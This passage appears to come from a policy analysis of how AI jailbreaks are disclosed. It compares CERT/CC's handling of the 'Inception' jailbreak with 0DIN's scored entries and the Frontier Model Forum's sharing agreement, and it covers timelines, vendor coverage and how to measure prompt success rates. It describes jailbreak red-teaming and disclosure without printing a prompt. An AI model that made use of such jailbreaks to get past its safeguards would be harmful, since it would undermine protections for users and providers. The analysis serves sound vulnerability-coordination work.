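The Forum argues for narrow definitions of a reportable incident and would leave near misses and less serious events to voluntary sharing. It warns that companies will share less if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report. Its members would have to comply, so they benefit from a narrow rule. The argument still has some merit for jailbreaks, because if every successful prompt counted as an incident, an authority could receive thousands of reports and have trouble finding the few that mattered. A duty limited to jailbreaks that work reliably on several companies' models would produce far fewer reports, but someone would need to test the jailbreaks first.

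### The April case under other rules

0DIN already existed in the spring of 2025, so its approach and the Forum's agreement are both realistic comparisons with what CERT/CC did. The 0DIN column below is based on the jailbreak entry described above.

| | CERT/CC's April case | 0DIN's approach | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes the finder's report? | CERT/CC | 0DIN | A member company, if willing |
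| How many of the eight April providers are covered? | Seven | Seven | Five |
| Does the public see model names and test dates? | No | Yes | No |
| Does the public see vendors' answers? | One | None | None |
| When does the public learn of the jailbreak? | 50 days after the first notices | At least 228 days after the first test | Possibly never |

If Kuszmar had taken Inception to 0DIN, its staff would have run the prompts on named models and given each model a score and a date. A researcher who tried something similar in May and was refused could then have checked whether the model was the same one. DeepSeek could still have called the result a traditional jailbreak, but "Not Affected" would have been harder to defend if a specific DeepSeek model had a high score.

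The public would probably have waited longer. If 0DIN had taken 228 days from 6 March, when CERT/CC sent its first notices, the entry would have appeared on 20 October 2025 instead of 25 April. X would have had plenty of time to respond if 0DIN had told it early. Customers of the other services would have had no warning in those months unless they paid for one.

0DIN's format would also need a small addition to record a success rate, which is how many times testers tried each prompt and how many times it worked. Those counts would make it meaningful to label a flaw "mitigated but not eliminated", a status that none of these organisations uses in the records described here. For example, if a prompt worked in 14 of 20 attempts in March and in 2 of 20 after a provider changed its filter, the new status would be accurate when listed with both results, whereas "affected" would hide the improvement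 and "fixed" would be false.

Even if a prompt fails 20 times in a row, its true success rate could be as high as about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 failures in a row. Testers should also try several paraphrases of the prompt. All this testing costs money, which is an argument for having one organisation do it for everybody, and perhaps for letting 0DIN charge for it.

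If OpenAI, for example, had accepted Kuszmar's report, the Forum's agreement would have let it send the prompts to the other members the same day. Microsoft would then have received them, although CERT/CC's note has no entry for it, and Meta would not have had to wait 12 days longer than Google. Amazon would also have been warned, though neither of CERT/CC's lists included an Amazon service. But DeepSeek, the only company whose answer CERT/CC published, would have heard nothing through the Forum, and neither would Mistral AI or xAI.

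The Forum announced the agreement three weeks after CERT/CC's first notices and spent the next year working out the procedures for sharing. In March 2025, a member might therefore have had the right to share Inception before there was a reliable way to do it.

CERT/CC could combine the two approaches by sending a jailbreak to the Forum for its six members and writing directly to the three other providers on the same day, with the same test results for all. It would then publish one table of models, attempts and dates alongside the vendors' statements. The Forum is exploring how to share information with governments, but it has not announced an arrangement with CERT/CC or any other coordinator. Its members would also have to accept that a report sent through the Forum could lead to a public note naming them, which might make some less willing to take part.
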